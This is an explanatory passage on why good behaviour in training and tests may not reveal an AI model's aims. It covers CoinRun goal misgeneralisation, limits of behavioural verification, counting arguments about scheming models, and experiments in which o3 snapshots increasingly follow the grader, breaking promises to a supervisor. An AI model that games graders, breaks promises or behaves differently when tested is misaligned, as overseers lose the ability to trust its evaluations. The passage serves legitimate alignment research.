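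If nobody has measured a danger, both readings fit all the records, and the choice between them depends on inductive bias. A preference for short descriptions might well favour the intended reading, since "safe" seems simpler than an account of experts and their tests. But as the Game of Life example showed, honest translation can take a longer description than simulating people when a network's concepts are very different from ours. These arguments therefore make the intended meaning plausible but don't establish it, and Assumption 4.11 largely assumes it.

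The assumption is still weaker than identifiability, because the predictor only has to avoid ruling out the intended reading. The protection this provides depends on how much probability that reading keeps. Suppose releasing an answer has an 80 percent chance of causing harm under the intended reading and none under the rival. The predictor will estimate the risk at 8 percent if the intended reading has a probability of 0.1, but at 0.08 percent if it has a probability of 0.001. The worst-case guardrail from 2024 would use 80 percent in both cases, if α were small enough to keep the intended reading in the set.

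Bengio and colleagues recommend testing both assumptions, for example by comparing answers about whether X is true with answers about whether somebody said X, and by checking that answers stay the same after translation. These tests could catch a predictor that repeats common claims. To catch one that reports expert opinion, testers would need cases where the raw measurements contradict the experts. They could create such cases by removing later corrections from the dataset, but only for mistakes already discovered. All this is still to be done, since the paper sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm.

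### Dangerous predictors and hidden knowledge

Even if the posterior is sound, training might produce a predictor that deviates from it in a dangerous way. The paper's safety theorem limits the probability of this to at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The theorem doesn't show that either number is small.

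The paper argues that they should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the guardrail has to miss the danger every time. If each miss had a probability of 0.01 and the misses were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues say this number is only illustrative. It would be much too low if a single misunderstanding caused all the misses. Suppose that, among untrained predictors at some level of loss, one in a million misread "harm" in a way that hid the danger on every turn. The relevant share would then be at least one in a million.

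If the posterior favours such a misreading, the predictor may not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the risk is calculated from the posterior. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that they have only partly addressed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to output the latent claims behind a prediction, which should reveal whatever the predictor can express in words. But the network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements, and it might make internal deductions that never appear in its answers.

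They argue that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution, because a hidden optimiser inside the network would either show up in the explanations or have to depart from the posterior in many coordinated ways, which training should make rare. This reasonably answers the worry that a predictor might conceal something. It doesn't help if "safe" means "what experts would call safe" under the posterior itself. A predictor could then match the posterior exactly, conceal nothing, and still classify a compound as safe when the experts had missed its danger.

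## Inferring a model's aims from good behaviour in training and tests

Developers judge most AI models by their behaviour. A model's aim here means the goal that best describes what it would do in all situations, including those nobody has tried. To infer from good behaviour in training and tests that a model is well aimed, developers need realizability, meaning that training could produce a well-aimed model. They also need identifiability, which fails if a model with a different aim would have behaved just as well.

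Good behaviour is still evidence of good aims. Suppose a training method produces well-aimed models 50 percent of the time, badly aimed models that fail the tests 30 percent of the time, and badly aimed models that pass them 20 percent of the time. A model that passes is well aimed with probability 50/70, or about 71 percent. Running the same tests a thousand more times does not change that figure, because all the remaining candidates pass them.

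### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the end therefore earned the same reward in every training level.

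The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This was goal misgeneralisation, since the reward was never wrong.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so a success rate can be misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

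The agents could also have been pursuing a wrong aim other than "go right", such as reaching the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the critic and the part of the network that chose the moves had learned different proxies for getting the coin.

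In a maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines, but the training reward fits "yellow things" exactly as well as "lines".

### When the training data do separate the aims

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training on levels with coins placed in only the rightmost 20 percent. These levels are separating observations because an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

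A few observations that distinguish the intended aim from a proxy are not always enough to rule out the proxy. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around that corner during training, the agents kept heading for the corner, and they stopped relying on it only once the region was quite large. In another experiment, agents rewarded for opening chests learned to hoard keys, because keys were scarce in training. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, though half were useless. In both cases the proxy was imperfect even in training, so an ideal learner with unlimited data would have ruled it out. Real training uses limited data and imperfect learners, and its inductive bias can outweigh a modest amount of evidence.

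### What a test can verify

Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. Reizinger and colleagues point out that models with the same test loss can differ in how they extend a rule to new kinds of prompt, how they learn from examples in a prompt, and how readily further training changes them. Suppose every training text is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Two models could agree on all such texts but differ on a prompt that starts with b. One might add enough a's to match the number of b's, while the other might write only b's. The test data contains no such prompts, so the test loss doesn't depend on how the models continue them.

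Even prompts that do occur can be too rare to affect the average loss much. If a bad answer adds 20 to the loss on one prompt in a billion, the average rises by 0.00000002.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem about testing. An alignment hypothesis is a complete account of how a model would act in every possible interaction, and an evaluation regime is a finite test procedure. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if they give the same probability to every dataset the regime could produce. A hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

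- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- Some hypotheses allow the model's behaviour to depend on signs that it is being evaluated.
- There are two hypotheses that produce the same behaviour in all the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within the regime can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses. This is true, but the third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, as was the assumption that a training method is indifferent in the impossibility theorem for honest reporting. The second assumption is unnecessary when the untested situations look different from the tested ones. The CoinRun agent had no concept of being tested, but its behaviour on the training levels still fit both its actual aim and the intended one.

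The theorem also gives no estimate of how likely the bad hypothesis is. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and does not make testing useless. Tests can find failures and put limits on behaviour within the tested domain, but they can't certify how a model behaves everywhere without some further assumption about it.

A model can behave differently in tests and in use only if something it observes differs between them. Assuming the model is equally likely to be in either, let I be the information, in nats, that its observations carry about which one it is in. Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and use by at most √(2·I).

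Suppose an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. The presence or absence of guardrails gives I ≈ 0.216, so the share of risky crossings can rise by at most 0.66 from tests to use. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing would raise it by 0.5.

The bound is most useful when tests closely resemble use. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of the level fully reveals the change, so *I* is about 0.69. The bound is then above 1 and rules out nothing.

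### Bounding behaviour without knowing the aim

Developers may not need to identify a model's aim if they can put good enough limits on what the model will do. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt took this approach in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on how the agent could behave in environments where nobody has observed it. This is partial identification applied to behaviour. Several accounts of the agent's beliefs and goals may fit its observed behaviour, and the bounds cover the predictions of every such account.

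A much cruder calculation shows the idea. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 98 percent of ordinary levels, and 5 percent of the levels it will meet in use have the coin somewhere new. Its overall success rate will be between 93.1 percent, if it always fails in the new levels, and 98.1 percent, if it always succeeds. We can calculate this range without knowing what the agent is aiming at. As with missing reports, more data from ordinary levels would not narrow the range.

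An interval like this is reassuring if the worst possible failure is a missed coin, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic, because the developers can't rule out catastrophe in one case out of twenty.

### Do most of the models that fit have bad aims?

Some people use a counting argument to argue from non-identifiability to a forecast of a model's aims. They argue that many different aims would lead a capable model to behave well in training, and that developers want only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others. Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where it concerns models that behave well in training as a means to some other goal.

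Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise at all. Take 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, 100 of them labelled. The other 900 can be labelled in 2^900 ways, all of which fit the 100 known labels. Only about one in a billion of these ways gets at least 60 percent of the 900 right. Yet trained networks routinely do far better than that on new pictures. Training doesn't sample evenly from everything that fits, so the number of bad candidates is a poor guide to the probability of getting one.

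This is a strong objection to counting every candidate equally, but it doesn't show that training favours good aims. The bias that helps a network recognise new cats also led the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. A better argument for either conclusion would have to weight each candidate by how readily training finds it.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how such weights work for a Bayesian learner. They compare two regions of a network's possible weights, a simple solution U and a complex one V. After n examples, leaving out smaller terms,

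log odds of U over V ≈ n·(L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U)·log n

where L is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. A simpler solution has a lower λ, and more of the nearby weights do almost as well.

Suppose U's loss is 0.001 higher than V's and its λ is 2 lower. The complexity term dominates until about 20,000 examples, so until then the learner favours U, which is simpler but less accurate. If U is a misaligned shortcut and V is the intended solution, the learner can favour the shortcut at first even when the training signal is flawless.

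If the two losses are exactly equal, the odds in the shortcut's favour grow in proportion to n², so ten times the data multiplies them by a hundred. Data can't change the odds between two exactly equivalent settings of the weights, but each region also contains slightly worse settings, which the data gradually rule out. The complex region loses more of these, so the odds shift towards the shortcut.

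The formula is for Bayesian learning, and gradient descent doesn't always find the settings a Bayesian would prefer. The formula also doesn't show whether good aims are simpler than bad ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives reasons on both sides of a similar question. A schemer, which behaves well only to serve a long-term goal, and a fitness-seeker, which wants whatever training selects for, each have one goal that applies everywhere, so training might favour both. But a schemer also needs some reasoning about when to stop behaving well. Since it never uses that reasoning in training, it might gradually lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

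Non-identifiability by itself supports neither optimism nor pessimism. A training method that yields a good model 99 times out of 100 and one that does so once in 100 could both produce models that pass every test. (Kosoy and Hubinger's disagreement about how closely training resembles deployment also depended on a quantity of this kind.) Choosing between optimism and pessimism requires finding out what training favours.

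### Giving a model contrasting beliefs

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what the developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The second aim is especially hard to detect with ordinary tests, because both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believes.

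The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if some claim about the grader were true. They used documents because telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well: a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. The documents described what people or graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't just copy behaviour from them.

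Changing the belief about the grader alone was not enough either. A model that reads that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. So the researchers made two copies of each model:

1. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f and that the users prefer the opposite.
2. The other copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses f.

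A model that follows the grader uses f more in the first copy, and one that follows the users uses it more in the second. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better in itself. In other versions, the company's leadership or an invented European law replaced the users.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

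They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

The most striking test involved honesty. A model had made a promise to its supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking it.

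| Snapshot | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale that the researchers use for coding styles. Someone who tested only the late copy in the last column would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time, even though its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

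In another experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that training can favour the wrong one of two aims that usually coincide. The situations tested were mostly coding, though, and the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured one side. Their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, because both would follow the grader.

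The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for one failed replication to show why the effect did not appear.

### Which traits spread in training

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, helps explain how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, while the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the trait's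 share would rise from 20 percent to 0.12/0.44, or about 27 percent.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a toy model trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, that training can change how common a trait is even when the reward ignores it. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how strongly an irrelevant trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function stayed the same. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

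If two aims always earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and this kind of selection doesn't change their ratio, just as data don't change the odds between equivalent hypotheses. The rise of grader-following in o3 therefore suggests that grader-following earned more reward than whatever it replaced. That could happen if some graders rewarded things the developers didn't intend, or if thinking about the grader helped the model find high-scoring answers.

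More varied training may strengthen this effect. If 1,000 rounds of training all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, that habit can be reinforced at most 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out very improbable, provided the environments are diverse enough.

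In CoinRun, moving the coin helped because "go right" then failed in some training levels. Seeking reward, by contrast, doesn't fail in any environment where the model correctly guesses what the grader wants, so adding such environments won't lead training to penalise it. But trying to do what the developers intend also works across environments, at least where the graders are accurate. Variety should favour both strategies over narrow habits, but it doesn't determine which of the two the model learns.

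### Training that carries over

Developers can also try to influence which aim a model starts with. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in a model's initial training data affects how well aligned the model is later, and that further training weakens these effects without removing them. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for good traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These results count against the idea that good behaviour in training is usually a narrow habit. But they come from tests, and a model that had learned to recognise what graders like might do well on many of the same benchmarks.

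In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test whose fictional dilemmas were very different from the training situations. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test could not have known that this last improvement was so narrow.
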